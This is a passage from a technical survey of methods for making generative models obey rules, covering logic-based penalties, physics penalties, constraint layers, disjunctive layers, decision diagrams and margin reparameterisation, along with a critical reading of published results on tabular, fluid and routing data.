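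With Łukasiewicz operators, the first wording is completely true whenever the two values add up to 1, while the second wording's truth value is the difference between them. At 0.5 and 0.5, the first wording gives no penalty and the second gives the largest possible. With product operators, the two wordings differ much less. The objection is sound, but how much it matters depends on the operators and the rule. It doesn't affect a rule with a single predicate, such as "every point is on the grid", because there is nothing to reword.

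### Adding a Logic Tensor Network to a GAN

Upreti and Belle (2026), in *Logic Tensor Network-Enhanced Generative Adversarial Network*, used an LTN to train a generator, and called the result LTN-GAN. Its generator minimises

$$L_G = \alpha L_{\text{adv}} + \lambda_e L_{\text{logic}} + \beta L_{\text{aux}}, \qquad L_{\text{logic}} = 1 - \frac{\sum_i w_i\,\mathrm{Sat}_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

$L_{\text{adv}}$ is the ordinary adversarial loss. $\mathrm{Sat}_i$ is the score of rule $i$ over a batch, and $w_i$ is that rule's weight. $L_{\text{aux}}$ is an optional term that, for handwritten digits, rewards images of the requested digit. Because the logic loss averages over the rules, high scores on several rules can hide a low score on one.

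The penalty weight $\lambda_e$ rises with the training epoch $e$, much as the CAN's weight did. In the simplest task, it goes from 0.05 to 0.30 over the first 80 of 100 epochs. For the rings, the paper gives three ranges: 2 to 10, 0.1 to 0.5 and 0.01 to 0.2.

The paper's formula for "for all" is the power mean with $p = 2$, which LTNs normally use for "there exists". This mean gives more weight to high truth values, although Upreti and Belle write that it makes the score sensitive to low ones. In their appendix, they describe the score as close to a minimum, so the code may differ from the formula.

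Three of the four tasks involve points in a plane. In the grid task, every point must lie near one of four centres, and each centre's cell must contain at least one point. The ordinary GAN placed 607 of 1,000 points correctly, and LTN-GAN placed all 1,000 correctly. In the ring task, points must lie on two concentric rings and avoid the gap between them. The ordinary GAN put 231 points on the inner ring and none on the outer one, while LTN-GAN put 291 on the inner and 188 on the outer.

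### How much of the improvement comes from the rules?

In the grid task, all four versions trained with rules put every point on target, so the penalty probably works there. But a version of LTN-GAN without constraints put only 57 points on target, compared with 607 for the ordinary GAN. Neither had explicit rules, so something else caused this 550-point gap, which is larger than the 393-point improvement the rules appear to bring. The paper doesn't report how much results vary between repeated runs, so we can't tell how much of these differences is due to chance.

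Much of the grid's structure was also built into the generator, which assigns each noise vector to one of the four centres and adds an offset to that centre. Coverage of the grid fell from 0.745 for the ordinary GAN to 0.638 for LTN-GAN, and to 0.179 when the penalty weight rose quickly.

The ring results are stronger evidence. Versions with rules scored between 0.92 and 0.97 for placing points on or near the rings, while the two without rules scored 0.52 and 0.46. However, the simplest set of rules balanced points between the rings better than the full set, 0.929 against 0.785, and matched or nearly matched it on the other measures. This contradicts the claim in the paper's discussion that overly simple rules reduce balance. The rules also describe where the rings are, so a short program could have drawn the points without training.

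"Logic satisfaction", the weighted average of the rule scores, is weaker evidence than these counts. Upreti and Belle didn't measure it for the ordinary GANs, whose scores are listed as "N/A" in one table and as 0.000 in others. When the predicates are neural networks, the published algorithm can update them in the same step as the generator, to lower the same loss. Satisfaction could then rise because the predicates have become more lenient.

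In the simplest task, the predicates are fixed functions, so it is possible to check what the score rewards. The data form a round cloud of points centred on the origin. A point $x$ gets the truth value

$$\sigma(3 - \lVert x \rVert_\infty) \cdot \exp\!\big(-\tfrac{1}{2}(\lVert x \rVert / 2.5)^2\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, $\lVert x \rVert_\infty$ is the larger of the point's two coordinates, ignoring signs, and $\lVert x \rVert$ is its distance from the origin. The first factor should keep points inside a square, and the second should keep them near the middle.

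Rule satisfaction can reach at most 0.95, when every generated point is at the origin. Real points would average about 0.74 if they follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 in each direction, which is the target in the paper's own metrics. LTN-GAN scored 0.916, so it satisfied the rules better than real data would. Its error in the standard deviation was 0.719, compared with 0.175 for the ordinary GAN, which suggests that the rules made the generated points cluster too tightly.

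LTN-GAN without constraints also scored 0.916 on this task. Upreti and Belle suggest that it still benefited from the soft predicates, but in that case the explicit rules added nothing to satisfaction.

The quality scores for the same task, 0.183 for the ordinary GAN and 0.470 for LTN-GAN, are also doubtful. Half of each score is a "statistical quality", which the paper defines as 1 / (1 + error in the mean + error in the standard deviation). This formula reproduces the published value for every version of LTN-GAN. For the ordinary GAN it gives 0.55, but the table has 0.165, 0.3 times that. The paper mentions a penalty for low logic satisfaction, which would explain the difference if it was applied to the ordinary GAN, whose satisfaction is given as 0.000 but was not measured. Without that reduction, the ordinary GAN would beat LTN-GAN's 0.465 on this half of the score.

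The handwritten digit experiment provides little evidence either way. The main text describes it as a five-step demonstration, although an appendix gives 100 epochs. Quality rose from 0.360 to 0.395 with the rules, but it reached 0.392 with everything except the rules, so the rules account for only about 0.003 of the gain.

### Penalising departures from a physical law

A physics penalty measures the departure from a physical law without converting it to a truth value. For example, an incompressible fluid can't pile up or disappear, so the difference between the flow into and out of any small region, called the divergence, must be zero. *Enforcing imprecise constraints on generative adversarial networks for emulating physical systems* (Zeng, Wu and Xiao, 2019) adds a penalty of this kind to a Wasserstein GAN.

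Many physical laws are known only approximately. An engineer may not know a fluid's viscosity, or may have to use a simplified model of turbulence. Zeng and colleagues therefore allow a tolerance $\varepsilon$. If $\mathcal{H}(G(z))$ is the squared departure of a generated output from the law, the penalty is

$$C = \mathbb{E}_z\big[\max\big(\mathcal{H}(G(z)),\, \varepsilon^2\big)\big]$$

and the generator's loss increases by $\lambda C$. A departure smaller than $\varepsilon$ leaves the penalty at a constant value with no gradient, so only the adversarial objective affects that output. In practice, they replace $\mathcal{H}$ with $\log(\mathcal{H}+1)$, so that the huge departures at the start of training don't swamp the adversarial loss.

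The penalty's gradient doesn't pass through the discriminator, so it still reaches the generator when the discriminator has become too good to provide a useful signal. Zeng and colleagues contrast this with Stinis and colleagues' approach of giving the discriminator the size of the departure as an extra input.

In their main experiment, they trained on 20,000 flow fields, each combining a steady stream with a source at the centre. Each field had two velocity components at every point of a 32-by-32 grid, or 2,048 numbers, but only three parameters determined them all. The training fields had an average divergence of 0.64 rather than zero, because calculating divergence on a coarse grid introduces errors.

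The ordinary GAN's fields looked as good as the constrained GAN's, but their divergence was almost ten times that of the training fields. The constrained GAN's divergence reached the same level as the training data's. The constrained GAN also converged faster in training and produced smoother fields, although the penalty did not target smoothness.

These results depended on the weight. At $\lambda = 0.2$, the divergence matched the training data. At 0.02, the penalty had too little effect. At 2, the divergence fell to a tenth of the training data's, but the fields no longer looked like the training flows. The generator can satisfy the law without producing a useful flow, since even a motionless fluid has zero divergence. Similarly, a Mario level can satisfy the pipe rules by having no pipes. Zeng and colleagues recommend choosing a weight that keeps the two parts of the loss similar in size,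 and monitoring both during training.

They also tried three tolerances. The divergence was low with $\varepsilon = 0$ and $\varepsilon = 1$, but with $\varepsilon = 2.3$ it was higher and fluctuated during training. Generated fields kept crossing the threshold, so the penalty's gradient repeatedly switched on and off. In a second experiment, which generated circles, a larger tolerance made the circles noisier.

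In both experiments, an exact constraint worked at least as well as one with a tolerance. This is unsurprising, because the law was known exactly and the tolerance only relaxed it. A better test would use a slightly wrong law, where an exact penalty would push the generator away from the real data. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't study training data that break the law because of contamination or measurement noise, which would be common with real instruments.

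## How can a generator be built so that no output breaks a rule?

To enforce a hard constraint, a generator needs a final step that can produce only valid outputs. For numerical rules, this step can be a constraint layer, which calculates each value's allowed range and moves any value outside that range to the nearest limit.

Guaranteeing that no output breaks a rule is simple when each rule concerns one column. When rules link columns, keeping one value can leave no valid value for another. Suppose the first column must be at least as large as the second, and the second must be above 5. If a generator outputs 3 for both columns, the first value breaks no rule by itself. But if the correction layer keeps it, the second value must be both above 5 and at most 3, which is impossible. Stoian and colleagues avoid this by working out, before training, what each column must satisfy so that the columns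 after it still have valid values.

### Eliminating one column at a time

The developer first puts the columns in order, from $x_1$ to $x_D$. A program then goes through them backwards, starting with the last. In a linear inequality, a positive weight on a column sets a lower bound on that column, and a negative weight sets an upper bound. The last column has a valid value whenever all its lower bounds are compatible with all its upper bounds, so the program combines every upper bound with every lower bound into a new rule that no longer mentions the column. If $a$ and $c$ are positive numbers, and $A$ and $C$ contain only the other columns, the combination is

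$$-a x_j + A \ge 0 \quad\text{and}\quad c x_j + C \ge 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad cA + aC \ge 0$$

If either rule is strict (above zero rather than at least zero), the new rule is strict too. The program keeps the new rules and those without $x_j$, then moves to the previous column. This procedure is called Fourier-Motzkin elimination. In the example, the rules $x_1 - x_2 \ge 0$ and $x_2 - 5 > 0$ combine into $x_1 - 5 > 0$, so the first column must also be above 5.

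After this preparation, the layer corrects each generated row in the forward direction. For column $i$, it inserts the values it has already fixed into the rules for that column and finds the highest lower bound $l_i$ and the lowest upper bound $u_i$. Apart from a small adjustment for strict rules, the output for a generated value $\tilde{x}_i$ is

$$\mathrm{CL}(\tilde{x})_i = \min\big(\max(\tilde{x}_i,\, l_i),\, u_i\big)$$

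| Generated row | First column (above 5) | Second column (above 5, at most the first) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (7, 3) | 7 stays | 3 becomes 5.1 | (7, 5.1) |
| (3, 3) | 3 becomes 5.1 | 3 becomes 5.1 | (5.1, 5.1) |

There is no smallest number above 5, so the layer adds a small step to the bound, here 0.1. Stoian and colleagues write that their software uses the smallest positive number the computer can represent. Taken literally, this would fail for the rule in the example, because the computer would round the sum back to 5. The step must be large enough to change the rounded sum, so Stoian and Giunchiglia recommend choosing it with the machine's precision in mind.

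The same method covers equalities, which standard generators fail to learn from data. A developer can write "the total equals the sum of the parts" as two inequalities, one in each direction. If the total comes last in the order, its lower and upper bounds both equal the sum of the parts, so the layer replaces the generated total with that sum.

### What the guarantee covers

Stoian and colleagues prove that if all the rules can hold at once, every output of the layer satisfies them. This is true regardless of the training data or how well the generator has learned, even for an untrained network. If the rules contradict each other, elimination ends with a false statement about plain numbers, such as −1 ≥ 0, so a program can find the problem before training starts.

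The layer also leaves valid rows unchanged. When no rule is strict, it changes invalid rows minimally, meaning that no other valid row is at least as close to the generated one in every column. Several corrections can meet this definition. In the row with a maximum haemoglobin of 11.8 and a minimum of 12.6, both values become 11.8 if the maximum comes first in the order, or 12.6 if the minimum does. Changing both to 12.2 would be the smallest correction in straight-line distance, but all three corrections are equally minimal by this definition.

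The choice therefore depends on the order of the columns. Stoian and colleagues use the plain generator's results to choose the order, because they want to change least the columns whose distributions it already matches best. A developer who trusts the recorded minimum more than the maximum could put the minimum first.

Elimination can produce very many rules. Eliminating a column with 10 lower bounds and 10 upper bounds replaces 20 rules with 100. If half of those set lower bounds on the next column and half set upper bounds, the next step gives 2,500, and a third step like it gives more than 1.5 million. This growth happens when many rules share the same columns. Stoian and colleagues did not encounter it in any of their six tables. The 31 rules for WiDS, for example, compare separate pairs of columns, so eliminating one column of a pair leaves nothing to combine.

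### Training through the layer

In a GAN, the layer sits between the generator and the discriminator. The program first converts the generator's output to the table's own units, such as grams per decilitre, because the rules use those units. The layer corrects the row, and the program converts it back for the discriminator, which receives only valid rows.

The discriminator's gradient passes back through the layer to the generator. If a value is inside its allowed range, the layer changes neither the value nor its gradient. If the layer corrects a value, it sets it equal to a bound, so a small change in the generator's original value has no effect on the result. For example, if the layer raises a maximum of 11.8 to match a minimum of 12.6, the gradient for both numbers goes to the minimum. The loss doesn't directly discourage the generator from producing an even lower maximum, because the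 layer would correct that too.

With the layer in place, Stoian and colleagues found no violations for any generator, dataset or run. To test whether the layer also made the artificial rows more useful, they trained classifiers on those rows and tested them on real ones, so a higher F1 score means more useful data. The detection score is the F1 score of classifiers that try to spot artificial rows, so lower is better. The table gives averages over the datasets, but the usefulness averages exclude the News dataset because its task is to predict a number rather than a class.

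| Generator | Usefulness: no layer | Layer added afterwards | Layer in training | Detection: no layer | Layer added afterwards | Layer in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WGAN | 0.463 | 0.462 | 0.483 | 0.945 | 0.930 | 0.915 |
| TableGAN | 0.330 | 0.328 | 0.375 | 0.908 | 0.901 | 0.898 |
| CTGAN | 0.517 | 0.512 | 0.516 | 0.902 | 0.897 | 0.894 |
| TVAE | 0.497 | 0.495 | 0.507 | 0.869 | 0.875 | 0.868 |
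| GOGGLE | 0.344 | 0.348 | 0.409 | 0.926 | 0.925 | 0.925 |

Training with the layer raised usefulness by 6.5 points for GOGGLE and 4.5 for TableGAN, the two weakest generators. CTGAN, which had produced the most useful data before, gained no usefulness, although on average nearly half its rows had been invalid. So removing violations does not reliably make data more useful. It also did little to make the generated rows look real, and classifiers could still usually tell them from real ones.

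The layer hardly slows generation. In 29 of the 30 combinations of generator and table, it added at most 0.03 seconds to the time needed to produce 1,000 rows. In the other, it added 0.27 seconds to about 10 seconds.

### Adding the layer after training

When the layer corrects the output of a finished generator, it acts as a guardrail, with exactly the same guarantee.

Stoian and colleagues compared the quality of the data from each plain generator and its guarded version on six measures, three of usefulness and three of detection. The guarded version did better in 17 of the 30 comparisons, tied in one and did worse in 12. If each of the 29 untied comparisons were a coin toss, 17 or more wins would occur about 23% of the time. The measures also overlap, so these results are weak evidence of any general improvement.

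Of the 17 wins, 11 came in the 15 comparisons of detection and only six in the 15 comparisons of usefulness. A guardrail tends to make rows slightly harder to recognise as artificial, probably because it removes an obvious sign, but it hardly changes how useful they are for training other models. Averaged over the five generators, the F1 score for usefulness fell by 0.1 points with the guardrail and rose by 2.8 points when the layer was used during training.

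One possible reason is that training with the layer calculates the loss on corrected rows, so the network's weights adapt to the correction. A guardrail is applied only after training, when the weights have already been fitted to uncorrected rows. In a GAN, the layer may also help by removing violations before rows reach the discriminator, which then has to use other differences between real and generated rows and so gives the generator feedback on subtler errors. This second effect can't explain the result for GOGGLE, which gained the most and has no discriminator.

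### Rules that leave a gap

The rows that satisfy a set of linear inequalities form a single region without dents or holes, so every row on the straight line between two valid rows is also valid. Rules with "or" or "if" do not guarantee this. Stoian and Giunchiglia handle them with the Disjunctive Refinement Layer (DRL), which allows any combination of linear inequalities with "and", "or" and "not".

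Suppose a hospital prescribes a drug either at a low daily dose of 10 to 20 milligrams or at a starting dose of 50 to 80. Three rules express this:

- The dose is at least 10.
- The dose is at most 20 or at least 50.
- The dose is at most 80.

Each rule forbids one range of numbers, and together they leave two allowed intervals. For a dose outside both, the layer finds the nearest valid boundary on each side, if there is one, and chooses the closer one.

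| Generated dose (mg) | Output (mg) |
|---|---|
| 4 | 10 |
| 15 | 15 |
| 30 | 20 |
| 40 | 50 |
| 60 | 60 |
| 95 | 80 |

The output switches from 20 to 50 at 35, the midpoint of the gap, and a dose of exactly 35 becomes 50. This jump removes the in-between doses that a continuous generator cannot avoid. However, the output is constant on each side of the midpoint, so a small change to a generated dose of 30 does not change the result. The gradient through that column is therefore zero and cannot be used to tell whether 20 or 50 would have been better.

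With several columns, the layer again needs to eliminate them in advance, and Stoian and Giunchiglia extended Fourier-Motzkin elimination to do this. In their example, $x_5$ must be at least $x_1$ and at most $x_4$, and if it exceeds $x_2$, it must also be at least $x_3$. Eliminating $x_5$ gives two rules that the original wording did not state:

$$x_1 \le x_4 \qquad\text{and}\qquad (x_1 \le x_2 \;\text{ or }\; x_3 \le x_4)$$

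The second rule covers the two ways to satisfy the "if". Either $x_5$ is at most $x_2$, which is possible only if $x_1$ is also at most $x_2$, or $x_5$ is at least $x_3$, which is possible only if $x_4$ is also at least $x_3$. If the generator gives the first four columns the values 10, 5, 50 and 40, no value of $x_5$ works, because it would have to be at least 10, hence above 5, hence at least 50, but no more than 40. The layer corrects this when it reaches $x_4$ by raising it from 40 to 50, after which $x_5$ must be 50.

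The DRL's output is minimal relative to the order of the columns. Given the values already fixed for earlier columns, each column gets the value closest to the generated one that appears in any valid row. A small correction to an early column can therefore force a large correction to a later one. The number of rules can also grow very quickly during elimination, as it can for plain linear inequalities.

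### Does the more expressive layer give better data?

Stoian and Guinchiglia compared the DRL with three alternatives: no enforcement, discarding invalid rows, and the older layer with only the rules that are plain linear inequalities. As expected, the DRL eliminated violations in all 25 combinations of generator and table. The older layer left more than half the rows invalid in five combinations, and with it GOGGLE's violation rate on the loan table rose from 70.4% to 81.9%. Results varied enough between runs that this increase may be due to chance, but enforcing some of the rules clearly did not help with the rest.

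The DRL raised the F1 score for usefulness over the plain generators in 19 of 20 classification comparisons. The largest gain was 21.4 points, for GOGGLE on the CCS table, where the score rose from 0.039 to 0.253. Even after this gain, GOGGLE's data was still poor compared with that of CTGAN and TVAE, which scored 0.288 and 0.467 on the same table with the DRL. The exception was TableGAN on CCS, where the score fell from 0.196 to 0.163.

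Most of this improvement seems to come from enforcing rules at all, rather than from enforcing the more complicated ones. The DRL had a higher F1 score than the older layer in 13 of 20 comparisons, a statistically significant difference. On the other two measures of usefulness, it did better in 10 and 11 comparisons, and neither difference was significant. For GOGGLE on the website table, the older layer was clearly better, with 0.787 against 0.720. Developers who need rules with "or" to hold have a strong reason to use the DRL, but the extra rules probably won't make the data much more useful.

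The DRL corrects rows that break a rule instead of discarding them. Discarding them made the data less useful, as measured by F1, in 17 of 20 comparisons. Only 16.9% of TVAE's rows for CCS broke a rule, yet discarding them cut the F1 score from 0.325 to 0.024. The invalid rows may have been concentrated in a rare class, so that discarding them removed most of the examples from which a classifier could learn that class.

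The DRL takes more time than the linear layer. On the five tables, generating 1,000 rows took between 0.10 and 0.22 seconds with the DRL and between 0.05 and 0.15 seconds without it, averaged over the generators. Discarding took between 0.37 and 1.54 seconds on the four tables where it worked.

### Choosing among alternatives

Another design, *MultiplexNet* (Hoernle, Karampatsis and colleagues), rewrites the rules as a list of alternatives joined by "or", each a set of conditions joined by "and". The network ends in a separate transformation for each alternative, which can produce only values that satisfy that alternative. The network learns which alternative to use through an additional variable.

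Suppose an output must be at least 2 or at most −2. With the softplus function $g(x) = \log(1+e^x)$, which is always positive, the two transformations of a raw value $\tilde{x}$ are

$$h_1(\tilde{x}) = g(\tilde{x}) + 2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad h_2(\tilde{x}) = -g(-\tilde{x}) - 2$$

A raw value of 1 becomes 3.31 through the first and −2.31 through the second, and both are valid. Unlike a DRL, which has to choose the nearer side of the gap, this design learns which side to use. It also has a useful slope everywhere, because softplus is never completely flat.

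A softplus term changes even outputs that were already valid. A raw value of 3 becomes 5.05, so it isn't suitable as a guardrail for a finished generator. It also never reaches the boundary exactly. If a developer writes the maximum haemoglobin as the minimum plus a softplus term, the two can get very close but never be equal, as they must be for a patient with a single blood test. A layer that clamps values easily produces exact equality, sometimes too often.

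Hoernle and colleagues tested the design on a variational autoencoder that learned six rectangular clusters of points from 100 to 1,000 examples. The rules restricted the points to eight boxes, which covered the clusters and some empty space. All the outputs satisfied the rules, and the model fitted new data better than both a model with no rules and one with a logical penalty. The researchers say a GAN could use the method just as easily, but they did not test one.

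The number of alternatives can grow exponentially when a developer rewrites the rules. Twenty separate rules with two options each give more than a million combinations, and the network would need a transformation for each one. Hoernle and colleagues also note that some knowledge is hard to state in this form. Nobody knows how to express "a dog has four legs" as a formula about pixels, and the rule would be wrong for a photograph that doesn't show the legs.

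### Removing invalid choices with a decision diagram

For outputs made of discrete choices, a layer can block the choices that lead to a violation. *Constraint Reasoning Embedded Structured Prediction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) does this with a decision diagram, a network of nodes joined by arrows. Each arrow stands for a choice, and each path from start to end stands for a complete output. In an exact diagram, the paths represent all the valid outputs and no others.

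The method works for generators that make their choices in sequence. Suppose a driver must visit three towns once each and may not start with the first. For the first stop, the generator gives the towns probabilities of 0.30, 0.33 and 0.37. The start of the diagram has arrows only to the second and third towns, so the layer sets the first probability to zero and rescales the others to 0.47 and 0.53. A random draw selects the second town, and the layer follows its arrow to the next node. For the second stop, the generator gives probabilities of 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34. The layer removes the second town, which the driver has already visited, and rescales the others to 0.45 and 0.55. If the third town comes next, only the first is left, so the driver goes there last whatever probability the generator gives it.

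Every node in an exact diagram has at least one path to the end, so the generator can't get stuck, and the finished route is always valid. Choosing a town is a discrete step with no gradient, so the method replaces the comparison behind it with a very steep sigmoid when it calculates gradients.

Jiang and colleagues tested this in a conditional GAN that planned routes among up to 29 cities in Bavaria. A simulated driver had hidden preferences about which city to visit after which, and the GAN had to learn them from example routes. Without the diagram, about 0.1% of its routes visited every requested city exactly once. A repair step that restricted the route to requested cities and removed duplicates raised that share to 50% for requests of up to two cities, but the benefit nearly disappeared for longer requests. With an exact diagram, all routes were valid at every length.

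Valid routes from the GAN with the diagram and from the GAN with the repair step both achieved between 60% and 100% of the best possible score for matching the driver's preferences. The diagram's results were steadier, but its routes did not clearly match those preferences better.

Memory is the main limit. A diagram for visiting every city once must record which cities the driver has already visited, and 29 cities have about 537 million possible subsets. The full diagram was too large for the researchers' computer, so they built only the part that the current route needed, one step at a time. Looking one step ahead is enough for this rule, because any route without repeats can continue to the remaining cities. With delivery deadlines, a choice could meet every deadline so far and still make a later one impossible to meet, so a program would have to look further ahead to keep the guarantee.

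A "relaxed" diagram merges some nodes to save memory. It contains every valid output but also some invalid ones, so it no longer guarantees that outputs are valid. In the routing test, relaxed diagrams still gave more than 80% valid routes. A separate test used a network that turns written instructions into short programs. With the exact diagram, 100% of the programs were valid and 43.1% were correct, compared with 99.2% and 44.1% for the best relaxed diagram and 87.5% and 42.2% without a diagram. Accepting a few violations can therefore be reasonable in some applications, but not where a single invalid output is dangerous.

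Decision diagrams don't suit continuous values such as haemoglobin levels. A developer could divide the values into small steps, but Jiang and colleagues warn that the diagram might then become very large.

### Building in a physical law

Some physical laws are simple enough for a final layer to enforce directly. For example, a generator that adds fine detail to a coarse rainfall map should not change the total amount of water. The layer can divide the coarse map's total by the generated map's total and multiply every generated cell by the result. If the totals are 120 and 150 units, it multiplies each cell by 0.8, and the new total is exactly 120. This works as long as no cell is negative and the generated map contains some rain. The layer corrects only the total, so the map can still show a storm over the wrong valley.

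For an incompressible fluid in two dimensions, the generator can produce a different quantity from which valid velocities follow. It assigns a number, called the stream function, to each corner of a grid. The flow across each side of a cell is then the difference between the numbers at its two ends. If the corners of a cell have the values $\psi_1$ to $\psi_4$ in order, the total flow out of the cell is

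$$(\psi_2 - \psi_1) + (\psi_3 - \psi_2) + (\psi_4 - \psi_3) + (\psi_1 - \psi_4) = 0$$

If a generator outputs a stream function and a fixed layer computes the flow from it, the net flow out of every cell is zero whatever numbers the generator produces, so no fluid can pile up or disappear. Training doesn't need a penalty weight for this conservation law, but the data must obey the law exactly. The flow fields of Zeng and colleagues each had a source, where new fluid enters. Fluid flows out of any loop drawn around a source, but a stream function always gives zero net flow across a loop, so a generator with this layer could not have reproduced those fields.

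## Is a valid output also a realistic one?

A constraint layer makes every row valid, but a valid row can still satisfy a rule by an unrealistic margin. Suppose each row of a table records the pick-up and drop-off times of a taxi trip, and the drop-off must come after the pick-up. A 12-minute trip satisfies this rule, and so does one that lasts a millionth of a second. Upreti and Belle (2026), in *Generate in the Chart, Not on the Boundary*, trained a GAN with a constraint layer on 50,000 real trips from New York. Every generated drop-off followed its pick-up, but nearly every trip lasted almost no time.

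### The margin and the resolution ratio

The margin of the taxi rule is the trip's duration. Across a table, the margins have a distribution of their own, and a realistic generator has to reproduce it along with the distributions of the columns. Upreti and Belle predict how hard this will be from the resolution ratio

$$R = \frac{\sigma_s}{\sigma_m}$$

where $\sigma_m$ is the standard deviation of the margin and $\sigma_s$ is the largest standard deviation among the columns in the rule. A developer can calculate both from the raw data before training.

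The taxi records cover January 2024 and give times in seconds. If the trips are spread evenly over the month, the pick-up times have a standard deviation of about 773,000 seconds, or nine days. $R$ is about 1,100 for this rule, so the durations have a standard deviation of about 700 seconds, or 12 minutes. The table's other ordering rule, that the total payment must exceed the fare, has an $R$ of 3.6.

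Neural networks usually receive columns rescaled to a standard deviation of 1. On that scale, 12 minutes is less than a thousandth of a unit. A generator that gets each time right to within 1% of a standard deviation is still off by about two hours, so its trips might look like these invented examples:

| Pick-up | Generated drop-off | Drop-off after the constraint layer | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
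| 14:00 | 12:10 | 14:00 | almost zero |
| 09:30 | 12:45 | 12:45 | 3 h 15 min |
| 20:15 | 18:50 | 20:15 | almost zero |
| 11:20 | 13:05 | 13:05 | 1 h 45 min |

All four corrected trips are valid, but none is a plausible taxi ride.

The discriminator has the same difficulty. To tell a 12-minute trip from one of zero length, it needs a score that changes sharply with the difference between two columns but hardly changes with either column alone. A network can represent such a function with very large weights of opposite sign, but training starts from small weights and may never reach large ones. Checks on single columns don't help either, because cutting 12 minutes from every trip would move the average drop-off time by less than a thousandth of a standard deviation.

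The resolution ratio $R$ also helps to explain why all five generators tested by Stoian and colleagues so often broke the simple rules for faulty steel plates. Some of those rules require the coordinates of each fault's edges to be in order, and Upreti and Belle calculate an $R$ of about 1,800 for that table. Violations also have other causes. The intensive-care table, WiDS, has even higher violation rates although its maximum $R$ is only 4, and its 31 rules and many tied values explain those rates better.

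### Why a penalty reaches so few rows

LTN-GAN, the same researchers' earlier method, gives an ordering a truth value of $\sigma(m/s)$, where $m$ is the margin, $\sigma$ is the sigmoid and $s$ sets the width of the band in which the truth value changes. The truth value can distinguish realistic durations from unrealistic ones only if $s$ is close to the spread of the real durations, here about 700 seconds. With that $s$, a drop-off 10 minutes too early gets a useful gradient, but the gradient for one two hours too early is about 6,000 times smaller.

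Few generated trips fall inside the band. If a generator has learned the distribution of each column but not how the two times depend on each other, its trip durations are spread over days. Only about one trip in 2,000 then lies within 700 seconds of the boundary, and about seven in eight batches of 256 rows contain no such trip. Upreti and Belle prove that, in general, the share of rows with a usable gradient is proportional to $1/R$.

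A wider band would cover more rows but would make the penalty unsuitable for short trips. With $s$ set to two days, a 12-minute trip has a truth value of 0.501, so the penalty would keep lengthening trips until they lasted days. The proof covers only this sigmoid penalty. A penalty equal to the size of the violation would give every reversed trip a full gradient, but the gradient would drop to zero as soon as the drop-off passed the pick-up, so it would provide no information about how long a trip should last.

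The sigmoid penalty hardly helped in the experiments. Alchemy is a table of 202,579 molecules in which each molecule's internal energy must be higher at room temperature than at absolute zero. An unconstrained GAN satisfied the average ordering rule in 49% of rows, and adding the penalty to the generator's loss raised this to 58%. Using the truth values to reweight the discriminator's loss gave 51%, and passing them to the discriminator as an extra input gave 14%.

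A penalty can also improve validity while making the margins less realistic. In another test, Upreti and Belle generated chemical reactions with a chosen starting energy, under the rule that the energy at the peak of a reaction must exceed the energies before and after it. The penalty raised the share of valid reactions from 66% to 80%, but the energy gaps matched the real ones less well, and the average error in the starting energy more than doubled.

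### Why clamping piles rows on the boundary

To compare margins, Upreti and Belle use the Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) distance. Let $F_r(t)$ be the share of real rows with a margin of at most $t$, and $F_g(t)$ the same share for generated rows. The distance is the largest gap between the two:

$$\mathrm{KS} = \max_t \,\lvert F_r(t) - F_g(t) \rvert$$

It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that are completely separate. If half the generated trips last almost no time and no real trip does, the gap is already 0.5 at a duration just above zero.

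This is roughly what happens when a constraint layer corrects a finished generator. The layer moves every reversed trip to the boundary. It leaves the other trips unchanged, and most of them last for hours or days. If a share $v$ of the rows broke the rule, the KS distance is at least the larger of $v$ and $1-v$, minus a term proportional to $1/R$. For a large $R$, clamping therefore can't bring the distance much below 0.5, whatever the violation rate. The proof assumes, as before, that the generator has learned each column but not the dependence between columns.

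Training with the layer gave a worse result than applying the correction after training. The distance was 1.000 rather than 0.664 on Alchemy, and 0.574 rather than 0.345 on the taxi table. Stoian and colleagues, however, had found that usefulness improved more when they trained with the layer.

The likely reason is that training rewards the generator for relying on the layer. A trip on the boundary differs from a real one by only minutes, too little for the discriminator to detect, whereas an uncorrected trip may be off by hours. The layer also blocks the gradient of any drop-off it clamps, so no gradient moves the original value back into the allowed range. Upreti and Belle similarly suggest that the layer removes the generator's incentive to place the margin correctly. The raw margins were about a millionth of a unit throughout the distribution, which shows that the trips had collapsed.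 A KS distance of 1 alone would not prove this, since trips that were all slightly too short could also score 1.

### Rules that need an exact equality

An equality has no margin to learn, because the two sides must always match. In Alchemy, one of a molecule's energy levels must equal another level plus the gap between them. The rows that satisfy this form a flat surface inside the space of all rows. If a generator spreads its outputs continuously over the whole space, the probability of landing exactly on that surface is zero, just as a random number between 0 and 1 has no chance of being exactly 0.5. No penalty can raise this probability, and a developer who discards invalid rows would discard every row.

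In practice, a checker has to allow some tolerance. Upreti and Belle accepted an error of 0.05 on Alchemy, and 5.3% of the unconstrained GAN's rows then satisfied all the rules. A hard constraint can avoid the problem by calculating one column from the others. *Manifold-Aware Perturbations for Constrained Generative Modeling* (2026) instead proposes moving the training data slightly off the surface with random noise, training on the result and projecting the generated rows back. For linear equalities, this recovers the original distribution exactly if the generator has learned the noisy one.

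### Generating the margin directly

Upreti and Belle solve the problem by generating the margin instead of the second time. For the taxi table, the network outputs two unrestricted numbers, $z_1$ and $z_2$, and a fixed formula turns them into a trip:

$$\text{pick-up} = z_1, \qquad \text{drop-off} = \text{pick-up} + \mathrm{softplus}(z_2)$$

Softplus is always positive, so the drop-off always comes later. In a chain of rules, each value is likewise the previous one plus a positive amount. A value with both a lower bound $l$ and an upper bound $u$ becomes $l + (u-l)\,\sigma(z)$. The bounds come from the same elimination procedure as in the constraint layer, and the guarantee is as strong as that layer's for any set of linear rules that can all hold at once.

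The discriminator also works with these numbers. A program converts each real trip with the inverse formula, $z_2 = \log(e^m - 1)$ for a duration $m$, and rescales the result to a standard deviation of 1. Duration thus gets its own column, and the discriminator can detect a 12-minute difference in duration about as easily as a nine-day difference in pick-up time.

The method is called function-symbol grounding. In formal logic, a function symbol stands for a calculation that produces an object. LTN-GAN used the rule as a predicate to score finished rows, but this method uses it to produce part of each row. The new coordinates are called a chart, a term from geometry.

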